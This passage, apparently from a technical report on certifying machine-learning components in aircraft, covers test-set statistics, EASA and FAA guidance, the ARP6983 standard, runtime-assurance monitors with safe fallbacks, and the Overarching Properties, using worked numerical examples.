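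Engineers on the ground look for slower changes, such as a camera that fades with age or a new type of glider. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organizations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. They could retrain the network on the ground but would have to introduce the new version through a controlled change. As with MCAS, the risk is that the component changes without an update to its safety assessment.

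### How far a test score reaches

A loss is a number that scores each answer, here from 0 for right to 1 for wrong. The average loss over the test pictures is the test error. The average over all the pictures the camera could receive in service is the true error, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose the model is fixed and the n test pictures are independent samples of service conditions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two errors differ by at most e, with probability at least 1 − d, if

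n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For a margin e of 0.01 and a risk d of 0.001, the formula gives ln(2,000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 pictures. It works for any model, whatever its size, which makes it attractive for a component that nobody can interpret.

The model must be fixed before the team looks at the test pictures. If the team scored the network on its training pictures instead, the formula would have to hold for every network that training might have produced. The small runway network described earlier has 200,041 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 6.4 million bits in total, so there are about 2^(6.4 million) possible networks. Allowing for all of them in the simplest way raises the requirement from 38,000 pictures to about 22 billion. Sharper formulas exist, but a separate test set avoids this increase. It gradually loses that advantage if the team keeps using it to pick a better network.

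Even a good result falls far short of the targets for critical systems. With a test error of 0.5 percent and a margin of 1 point, the true error could be as high as 1.5 percent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would then give up to 540 wrong answers an hour. Reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ pictures. A test with no errors is stronger evidence, but by the 3/T rule, 38,000 pictures without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 13,000 per picture, at 95 percent confidence.

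The independence of the test samples matters at least as much. Durand and colleagues tested a runway detector on 3,488 pictures from nine flights. At the same risk of 0.001, the formula would give a margin of 3.3 percentage points if every picture were an independent sample, but 65 points if the pictures from each flight were so alike that a flight counted as one sample. The correct margin is somewhere in between, and it can't be calculated from the number of pictures alone.

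The calculation also fails when flight conditions differ from those in the test pictures. Suppose the network misses 30 percent of gliders over snow and 0.5 percent elsewhere, and that 1 percent of the test pictures show snow. The test error is about 0.8 percent. If the air taxi then moves to a city where half the flights are over snow, the error rises to about 15 percent.

Mathematical proof can cover inputs that no test has tried. Christensen and colleagues report that a tool called Reluplex was used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for collision avoidance. Engineers could state exactly what a safe answer was because those networks receive only a few numbers, such as distance and speed, but they cannot state exactly which pictures contain a glider.

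### EASA's AI levels

EASA also sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. These numbered levels are separate from assurance levels A to E.

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Possible use of the glider camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The human does both, with better information | It marks a glider on the pilot's screen |
| 1B | The human does both, with help in choosing | It suggests a turn |
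| 2A | The system can act, in cooperation with a human who can always override it | It flies the turn while the pilot watches |
| 2B | As 2A, but human and system work toward a shared goal | It and the pilot work out a new route together |
| 3A | The system does both, safeguarded by a human | It turns by itself, and a remote pilot can step in |
| 3B | The system does both, with no human involved | It turns, and nobody is watching |

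In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background, with no direct user or link to a decision.

A component with a low AI level can still cause harm. A pilot who trusts a bad suggestion from a Level 1B component may steer into a glider, and the safety assessment has to account for that risk.

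### Three EASA documents with different standing

| | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 | NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2024 | June 2026 | November 2025 |
| Standing | Guidance | Draft guidance | Draft specifications |
| AI levels | 1 and 2 | Adds 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Techniques | Supervised learning, with first objectives for unsupervised | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

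In supervised learning, developers train a network on examples labeled with the right answers. Unsupervised learning finds patterns without such answers, and reinforcement learning uses trial and error with rewards. Symbolic AI derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

Issue 02 can bind a particular applicant through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with unusual features, although it is not a rule and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA wrote in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in this way. For now, EASA accepts supervised learning only where the constituent contains no Level A or B items, and unsupervised learning only at Level D. It also refuses to lower the level of any item inside the constituent.

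**Proposed Issue 03** completes the technical scope of that roadmap, according to EASA (2026). A ten-week consultation on it ended on August 12. According to mefby, the draft would allow a one-level reduction for a system that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Conventional safety assessment gives no such credit. There is a good case for the credit when a camera spots gliders that pilots would miss, but the applicant would have to prove the benefit with the same limited kind of test data, and would then face less scrutiny.

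EASA's **NPA 2025-07**, a "notice of proposed amendment", starts formal rulemaking. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of its demands on high-risk systems. The proposal excludes learning in service and limits how critical an AI system may be. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-training site 120magl, the limit excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is the whole limit, it is looser than Issue 02's ban on Levels A and B.

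EASA's proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is meant to connect to the rules for each part of aviation. Until then, an aircraft maker has little to comply with. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses.

### The joint industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983 / ED-324, a standard for learned components. It is meant to fit between ARP4754B and DO-178C without changing either. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue that covers only supervised learning completed before use, and only up to Level C. If the functional hazard assessment calls for a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. It also excludes human factors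 and information security, which EASA's guidance covers.

The draft also has a unit like EASA's constituent but more flexible. It can contain several items or form part of one, which would suit a small network inside a larger program. According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a detector that is allowed to miss one glider in a thousand can meet its requirement and still miss the one in front of it. "Correct" therefore has to mean that the model errs no more often than the safety assessment assumed.

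The standard has not been published yet. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded the same status on October 2. The supporting information and worked examples are not due until June 2027, so the first users may get the objectives before the explanations. Even after publication, the standard will not be an accepted means of compliance until the FAA and EASA recognize it.

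### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets principles and research priorities but has no counterpart to EASA's list of objectives or its AI levels. The agency favors small steps and expects to rely on industry standards. Meanwhile, applicants agree on a means of compliance for each project, as Collins Aerospace did for its Level D network that recommends cruising altitudes.

The FAA's approach gives applicants more flexibility if their component is simple to test, but leaves other applicants with less certainty. Under EASA's approach, a company learns earlier what questions to expect, but some of those questions have no agreed answers yet. The two approaches may converge, because both authorities take part in aviation standards committees and most manufacturers want to sell in both the United States and Europe. Neither authority offers an established path to approval for a learned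 component at Level A or B.

The FAA's roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person. EASA uses nearly the opposite language when it refers to "human-AI teaming", but both agencies hold people and companies responsible for the result.

### Trials of the guidance

Issue 02's worked examples include a camera system that guides a pilot to the runway, the subject of Daedalean's first project with EASA, and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA says these cases apply the guidelines only partially. They show that engineers can carry out many of the steps, but they are not approvals of finished products.

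Research has since focused on steps that lacked a method. The European project MLEAP spent two years studying how to measure generalization, data completeness and robustness. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the project's final report, lists the partners as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Work on the operational design domain has also become more concrete. One method, tried on networks that compress the tables of a collision-avoidance system, produced a more detailed domain than earlier descriptions of the same use.

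The link between a model's score and the safety of the aircraft has received less attention, though it may be the most important one. Pai's 2025 paper addresses it for an emergency braking system with a learned object detector, using the safety assessment to derive the performance the network needs. This approach assigns a failure probability to software, which is a significant change in method.

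The following example of such a derivation uses invented numbers. Suppose a missed obstacle is a major failure condition, acceptable once in 100,000 hours, and an obstacle appears once in 100 hours. The detector may then miss one obstacle in 1,000. Suppose also that it takes five pictures of each obstacle and brakes if the network detects the obstacle in any of them. If the errors are independent, the network may miss the obstacle in up to 25 percent of pictures, since 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001. If fog spoils all five pictures, the extra pictures do not help, and the network may miss only 0.1 percent. The acceptable error rate per picture therefore differs by a factor of 250 depending on whether the errors are assumed to be independent.

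### Cost, thresholds and human-centered objectives

Companies worry about the cost of this work. Data are expensive to collect and label, and a team that needs 38,000 independent pictures for each of 20 conditions needs 760,000 in total. EASA replies that the effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. That helps with minor functions, but it helps less for a small company with a Level C product, which still faces most of the work and may not know in advance whether its evidence will be enough.

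That uncertainty is the more serious complaint. The guidance calls for adequate performance, sufficient generalization and representative data, but an applicant cannot test against words like "adequate". EASA could hardly publish one threshold for all components, because the right threshold depends so much on the system around the network, as the braking example shows. With a derivation like Pai's, an applicant can propose and defend a threshold. But the authority still has to judge the assumptions behind it, and two assessors could easily disagree about those involving fog.

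The objectives concerning people draw criticism from two directions. For Level 2 systems, EASA wants applicants to ensure that there is "no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating" the user. It may be unclear how an engineer should test a runway detector for this. The objective makes more sense for an assistant that talks to the crew, and EASA has to consider such systems because the AI Act covers them too. Still, an applicant should be able to explain in one sentence why an objective is irrelevant, and "no risk" is stricter than the standard aviation applies to parts as critical as wings.

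The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the proposals give AI too much authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA answers that a human can override a Level 2 system at any time, and that explanations should suit the person who needs them, since a pilot cannot use the detail that an accident investigator wants.

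The MCAS accidents support the pilots' argument about overrides. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An applicant who relies on a pilot to catch a network's mistakes should therefore have to test whether pilots catch them, including those that look convincing on the screen.

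## Switching from a learned component to a safe fallback in flight

Learning assurance is meant to show that a network is good enough before it flies. Engineers who use runtime assurance assume instead that the network will sometimes be wrong in flight. They add a monitor to detect when the network puts the aircraft in danger, and a switch to replace it with a simpler, trusted function. If this protection works, they should need less evidence about the network itself. This appeals to companies that have no established path to approval for a learned component at Level A or B.

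### The parts of the system

The main industry standard is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Its term for the less trusted part is the "complex function", which can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation development assurance. Examples include a neural network and a car part whose source code is unavailable. Every part that protects the aircraft from the complex function needs assurance.

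The table applies the standard to an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. The example is loosely based on a system demonstrated by Boeing and Collins Aerospace and described in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020). A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline, and the steering follows that estimate.

| Part | Job | In the taxiing aircraft |
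|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work in normal conditions | The network |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the trusted parts may use | A program that checks GPS readings against other sensors |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and selects which function is in control | A program that works out how close the aircraft is to the runway edge |
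| Switch | Passes on the output of the selected function and no other | A program between the network and the controls |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe after the switch | Braking to a stop |

A person can fill some of these roles. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe one of the standard's worked examples, in which a learning autopilot has two backups. A trusted recovery function takes over first, and the pilot can then disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

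Some designs have no separate recovery function. In the detect-and-avoid system that Torens and colleagues propose, the monitor restricts what the system may do, for example to horizontal maneuvers only, and turns the system off if no safe option remains. That is acceptable while a pilot can see other traffic through the window, but turning the system off creates a hazard in a pilotless air taxi.

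Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, stress that at every operating point the aircraft needs both a monitor that can detect misbehavior in the complex function and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers have to build it or prohibit use of the complex function at that point.

### From Simplex to an industry standard

The idea of switching to a safe fallback comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running system. A high-performance controller runs the system while a simple, well-tested one stands by. The simple controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover, which may be well before anything looks dangerous. Sha's 2001 paper on the architecture, "Using Simplicity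 to Control Complexity", discusses aerospace uses.

The Air Force Research Laboratory was using the term "run time assurance" by 2013. NASA slides describe work between 2015 and 2017 on small drones, with monitors for terrain, geofences and forced landings. When the FAA heard of this work, ASTM set up a working group, which published the first edition of F3269 in September 2017.

Simplex switches abruptly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts it with filters that change a command gradually. In the taxiing example, such a filter would gently steer the aircraft away from the edge instead of stopping it.

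One aim of the 2021 edition is to let a company upgrade the complex function after certification with little new approval work, because the safety argument depends on the other parts. This could save a lot of work for a company that often retrains its network. But a retrained network may go wrong more often, or leave the aircraft in different states when the recovery function takes over, so someone still has to check that the original safety argument holds.

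### How early the monitor has to act

Suppose the runway is 30 meters wide and the aircraft's outer wheels are 2 meters from its center. The aircraft can then be up to 13 meters off the centerline before a wheel leaves the pavement. It is moving at 15 m/s, about 29 knots, and because the network's estimate is wrong, it is heading toward the edge at an angle of 5 degrees. These numbers are invented, as are the delays:

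- 0.1 seconds for sensor data to reach the monitor
- 0.5 seconds for the monitor to confirm the problem
- 0.1 seconds to switch
- 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect

The total delay t is 1 second. If the brakes then slow the aircraft at a = 2.5 m/s², the distance it covers before stopping is

vt + v²/2a = 15 + 45 = 60 m.

At 5 degrees, the aircraft moves 60 × sin 5° ≈ 5.2 meters closer to the edge as it travels 60 meters forward. Adding 1 meter for error in the monitor's position estimate gives 6.2 meters. The monitor therefore has to act before the aircraft is 13 − 6.2 = 6.8 meters off the centerline. In ASTM's terms, the runway edge is the predefined bound, and 6.8 meters is the trigger threshold.

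| Speed and angle | Room needed | Latest trigger, measured from the centerline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 5° | 6.2 m | 6.8 m |
| 7.5 m/s, 5° | 2.6 m | 10.4 m |
| 15 m/s, 10° | 11.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 15 m/s, 5° growing to 10° during the delay | 10.8 m | 2.2 m |

Halving the speed helps so much because it cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The last row matters because the network is still steering during the one-second delay and may make the problem worse.

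A fixed threshold would have to suit the worst case, and an aircraft that stopped whenever it strayed 1.6 meters from the centerline would be nearly useless. ASTM allows thresholds that change during operation, so the monitor could use the aircraft's current speed and angle to calculate where it would stop. This would cause fewer needless stops but would complicate the monitor, which has to be correct.

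### The argument for a lower assurance level

Suppose leaving the runway would be catastrophic, so that the steering function needs Level A. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that under current practice for conventional software, the monitor and backup could be at Level A and the complicated program at Level C. Applying the same treatment to a network requires four premises:

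1. The monitor detects every dangerous output in time.
2. The recovery function is safe from every state in which it takes over.
3. No single cause can disable both the network and its protection.
4. False alarms are harmless.

If all four are true, the network cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and a lower level is reasonable.

The lower assurance level applies only to the network. The monitor still needs the highest level required of the function, and Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same rule to the input manager, switch and recovery function. Runtime assurance therefore saves work only if these parts are much easier to assure than the network. Cofer lists this as a potential problem and asks whether engineers can define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

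Fenn and colleagues set three conditions for reducing the network's assurance level. First, the network must be at Level C or higher, and the designers must not already have used the same protection to justify another reduction. Second, the monitor must correctly detect all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions. Third, no failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail. They think separating the network from the monitor could satisfy the third condition, but they are not sure that anyone can meet the first two. EASA's current guidance rules out any such reduction for items inside a learned constituent.

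### Errors the monitor cannot see

The taxiing network is easy to monitor because GPS can also measure the aircraft's position on the runway. The glider-spotting camera from the air taxi example is much harder to monitor. When its network misses a glider, the output is "no glider", which is correct for almost every picture. The glider broadcasts nothing, so a radio receiver can't detect it, and the air taxi's own speed and altitude look normal until the collision. A monitor could catch the error only by detecting the glider independently.

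Engineers can instead look for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. Cofer suggests monitoring its inputs and internal activity as well as its outputs. A separate visibility sensor, for example, could disable the camera in haze. This protects against conditions that engineers already know are difficult, but Fenn and colleagues point out two weaknesses:

- Many monitors that detect unfamiliar pictures are learned components themselves. Even a good one would not help with a picture that looks familiar but that the network still gets wrong.
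- Engineers learn where the network performs badly from tests done during its development. If they did that work to Level C, a Level A monitor would depend on Level C evidence.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider the internal workings of AI too opaque for strong assurance and prefer to guard it with simpler systems. But they acknowledge that in many physical systems the guards also need AI to perceive their surroundings. They propose several layers of different guards, each simpler than the one it protects, with conventional software at the bottom. These layers reduce reliance on any one network, but they do not produce a glider detector that meets Level A.

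The first premise is therefore reasonable when a trusted sensor measures the same quantity as the network, but it is probably false for a camera that detects things no other sensor can.

### When there is nothing safe to switch to

An air taxi landing on a rooftop might use hovering as its recovery function. Suppose it is descending at 3 m/s when the monitor detects an obstacle on the pad. With a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 m/s², it drops another

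3 × 1 + 3² / (2 × 2) = 5.25 m

before it stops. If the obstacle is less than 5.25 meters below, the recovery function cannot prevent a collision. The coverage rule would forbid the learned component from operating there, but every landing has to pass through those last few meters. Descending at 1 m/s reduces the distance to 1.25 meters but does not eliminate it. Hovering also uses up the battery, so it is a safe state only for as long as the aircraft still has enough charge to land somewhere else.

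*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) proposes a trusted safety layer for vertical landing that covers both obstacle detection and control. Both are necessary because even a perfect backup controller can land the aircraft on an obstacle if it relies on a faulty detector.

The recovery function also takes over in the worst conditions, because something has already gone wrong. In Schirmer's gyrocopter simulations, for example, strong wind carried some aircraft beyond the area reserved for the descent.

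Proving in advance that a recovery function is safe from every state can be very difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. For example, the aircraft could accept a new command only after checking that an escape plan would work afterward, and otherwise follow the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this approach prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the aircraft move and a first escape plan that exists before anything goes wrong.

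### A camera that misleads both

The Boeing and Collins system had three ways to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without the network. One added up GPS velocity measurements, another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third added up accelerations from the inertial sensors. The software used GPS when it could, image processing when GPS was missing or less accurate, and the inertial estimate when neither was available.

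These estimates depend on one another. Small velocity errors accumulate in the GPS position estimate, so the software used the image-processing estimate to reset it. The software also started the inertial estimate from whichever of the other two was better. If low sun leaves a bright streak beside the centerline, both the network and the image-processing program could misidentify it as the line. The next reset would then carry the same error into the GPS estimate, and it may spread from there to the inertial one. In that case, all three monitors would agree with the network on the wrong position. A monitor that obtained an accurate absolute position without relying on a camera would avoid this problem.

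Shared software can have the same effect. A network usually needs another program to prepare its images, and Fenn and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to give the monitor these prepared images too. The preparation program would then need to meet the monitor's assurance level. Otherwise, a fault in a Level C program could stop a Level A monitor from detecting a problem.

Giving the monitor separate sensors also has a drawback. Fenn and colleagues cite the counterargument that the main system will surely have better sensors, so the monitor should use the same inputs. Designers may therefore have to choose between a monitor with poorer data than the network and one that can err because of the same input problem.

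### False alarms on an active runway

A taxiing aircraft can stop safely on a runway only if no other aircraft is about to land behind it, so Boeing and Collins tried to minimize unnecessary stops. Their monitor could command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down reduces the room the aircraft needs and gives the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates. Another monitor checked whether the current images resembled the training data, which helped determine when the aircraft could return to normal speed.

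If the system can return control to the network, it may switch back and forth repeatedly while the aircraft stays near the threshold. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must prevent this. One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example switching away from the network at 6.8 meters and returning to it only below 3 meters.

### The value of a simple second channel

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) offer a way to calculate how much protection a simple backup adds. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. One had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail once in every 1,000 times it had to act. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

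With two ordinary channels, multiplying their failure probabilities can be badly misleading. Suppose 1 percent of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 10 percent of those and never on the others. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplication suggests that both fail together on 1 in a million. But both face the same difficult demands, so even if their failures on those are independent, the true figure is

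0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

a hundred times worse.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the second channel. They use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If the first channel fails on a demand with probability p_A and the second is imperfect with probability p_B, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

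The probability that the first channel fails can be multiplied by the probability that the second has a flaw, because a difficult demand makes the first channel more likely to fail but does not change whether the second has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby also make the worst-case assumption that a flawed second channel fails every time the first one does.

In the taxiing example, let a demand be a situation in which the aircraft will leave the runway unless something corrects its course. Suppose the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and assessors are 99 percent confident that the monitor, switch and braking function contain no dangerous flaw. The chance that both fail is at most

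10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Assessors must also allow for a cause that makes both channels fail, such as a misunderstood requirement. If its probability is C, the bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making the network ten times more reliable would reduce the bound only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If glare on a shared camera makes both channels fail in 1 demand in 10,000, the total rises to at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it due to the camera.

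The result applies only if the second channel could plausibly be perfect. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the network's errors is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1, not 0.01, and the bound is no better than the network's own failure rate. Such a monitor may still help a great deal, but engineers would need evidence about how often it and the network fail together. This seriously limits the result's use for learned monitors.

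The values of p_A and p_B also depend partly on judgment. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to the problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two values may not be independent. For example, an assessor who sees the network fail because of a bad requirement may reasonably doubt the monitor's requirements too.

False activations need a separate calculation. A reliable network reduces the risk of a missed danger, which requires both channels to fail, but it does not prevent the monitor from stopping the aircraft needlessly. Suppose demands occur once in 100 hours, so that the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand becomes 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the monitor stops the aircraft needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops leads to a collision, false alarms cause 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, five times the bound for missed dangers.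 A more sensitive monitor could then make the aircraft less safe by causing more needless stops.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best service evidence for this architecture comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot plays the role of the complex function, because a pilot can become disoriented or pass out in a hard turn. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example.

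Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, needs 1.5 seconds to respond and roll level, and then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g. It loses roughly 190 meters before the pull-up and 210 meters during it, so the system has to act at least 400 meters above the ground. If the system acted much earlier, it would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose, and they might turn it off.

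The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that an automatic switch can work in flight, but the conditions are unusually favorable. Sensors can measure the aircraft's position and speed, the terrain is already mapped, and the pull-up is a simple maneuver. A false alarm usually causes only a brief interruption. A camera looking for gliders lacks the first three advantages. Fenn and colleagues likewise find the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation "compelling" but doubt that it extends easily to learned functions.

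### Tests with learned components

To test the taxiing system, Boeing and Collins deliberately used poorly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. When the networks steered badly, the monitors slowed or halted the aircraft to keep it on the runway. The engineers also used software that took a formal specification and generated the logic for choosing monitors and commands, along with a proof that the logic was correct.

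Cofer does not report how many runs were made, how many departures the system missed or how many times it stopped needlessly. The demonstration therefore shows that the switch can handle a defect that GPS easily reveals, but we cannot use it to estimate how often the system would miss an error or stop needlessly. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA.

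Other researchers have looked for the network's errors before it is used on a runway. Fixing those errors reduces how often safety depends entirely on the monitor. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes searching Boeing's experimental taxiing network for failures, then debugging and retraining it. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, combine statistical analysis of a similar network with monitoring during operation.

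Collins later demonstrated the approach for collision avoidance, using a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as an intruder. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) explains that a neural network and a conventional backup each planned a way around the intruder. The runtime assurance software predicted where both plans would lead and chose between them. Its task is easier here than with the glider camera because the intruder broadcasts its position. The team tried different encounter angles, a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. A separate mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network showed a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

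Two projects from 2024 moved beyond simulation to flight tests with drones. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of a system for unmanned aircraft flying over cities. The system runs independently of the unassured autopilot, assesses risk during the flight, and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through a pilot. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), neural networks trained by trial and error controlled drones standing in for spacecraft, with runtime assurance as protection. Drone tests, however, involve much less danger than carrying passengers in an air taxi.

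The safety net that Christensen and colleagues studied for collision-avoidance networks comes closer to satisfying the first premise. Engineers identify in advance which table entries the network gets wrong, so the system doesn't have to detect unexpected errors in flight, at least at the points in the table.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the idea to systems that use much larger language and vision models, by placing a Simplex layer with a verified controller beneath those systems. The models would describe the surroundings in explicit terms, such as objects and distances, which conventional software could then check. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report flight tests. The checks would also depend on the accuracy of the description, which would omit a glider if the models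 failed to detect it.

### The 2026 report published by the FAA

NASA and the FAA have been interested in runtime assurance for some time, and they sought industry research on alternatives to ordinary development assurance. The resulting paper, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, is a case study of combined flight and engine control for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

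The FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assesses runtime assurance as one of several ways to reduce the risk from learned components. Another is contingency management, or planning what an aircraft will do when something goes wrong. The report concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and it calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models and more research on real-time monitoring. It therefore treats runtime assurance as a promising part of a solution, but not as a ready substitute for evidence about the network.

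## Arguing safety from intent, correctness and innocuity

A monitor and a fallback can limit the harm a network does, but the applicant still has to convince an authority that the whole system is safe. DO-178C lists objectives without the reasoning that connects them to safety, so an applicant cannot easily extend them to a network. Under a proposed alternative called the Overarching Properties, the applicant shows that the product has three properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) and writes out the reasoning.

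### The three properties

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the wording that a working group from government and industry settled on. Apart from small changes in word order, it is:

- **Intent.** With respect to the desired behavior, the defined intended behavior is correct and complete.
- **Correctness.** Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior.
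- **Innocuity.** If the defined intended behavior does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behavior is everything the stakeholders need from the product, including what safety specialists and regulators demand. The defined intended behavior is the written record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is whatever the applicant wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. The group avoided familiar words such as "requirement" and "validation" because people tend to ignore the definition of a word they think they know.

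The braking logic at Warsaw failed on intent, because its thresholds did not capture what the airplane needed to do in a crosswind. A spoiler program would fail on correctness if its author forgot about wheel speed. Innocuity concerns extras, such as the unused functions in a software library that a team installs because it needs two or three others. Strictly, the calculation that destroyed Ariane 501 was a failure of intent rather than innocuity. It served no purpose after liftoff, but a requirement left over from Ariane 4 called for it.

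The applicant must still define and follow a development process, control every version of the evidence, and assess the safety of the entire implementation, among other constraints. The applicant may also assume, without justification, that the stakeholders know enough to express the desired behavior, which can hide large gaps in their knowledge. Before the MCAS accidents, for example, Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's guidance were wrong in the same way about how pilots would respond.

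### Origin and standing with the FAA

The properties came from a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015 to distill existing objectives for systems, software and hardware into a small set. The working group then spent 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies by a European research project revealed deficiencies in those criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments.

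The FAA has not adopted the properties as a recognized means of compliance. In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (2021), Daw, Beecher and colleagues hoped that it would eventually do so in an advisory circular. Five years later, Paul and colleagues described the FAA and NASA as still considering the idea. An applicant can still propose the properties for a particular project. The working group meant them to supplement DO-178C, and a company that prefers DO-178C could keep using it.

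Holloway concedes that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient. Supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a product with all three properties is safe almost by definition if the desired behavior includes everything that safety requires. The main difficulty is establishing whether a product has them.

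### An argument in place of a checklist

Under DO-178C, the applicant and the authority mostly negotiate how the team will meet objectives that are already fixed. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, call this a checklist approach and think it works well for mature technology. With the Overarching Properties, the applicant also has to propose the objectives and justify them.

Take structural coverage. An assessor checks that the team measured it and resolved any gaps, and nobody has to explain what the result says about the safety of this particular program. For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centerline, an applicant might argue as follows:

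- **Conclusion:** The estimate is accurate enough to keep the aircraft on the runway.
- **Premises:** The aircraft can recover from any error below 3 meters. Larger errors are rarer in tests than the safety assessment allows. The test pictures represent the conditions of use.
- **Reasoning:** If larger errors are as rare in service as in the tests, the risk stays within the limit.
- **Defeater:** All the test pictures show the same runway.

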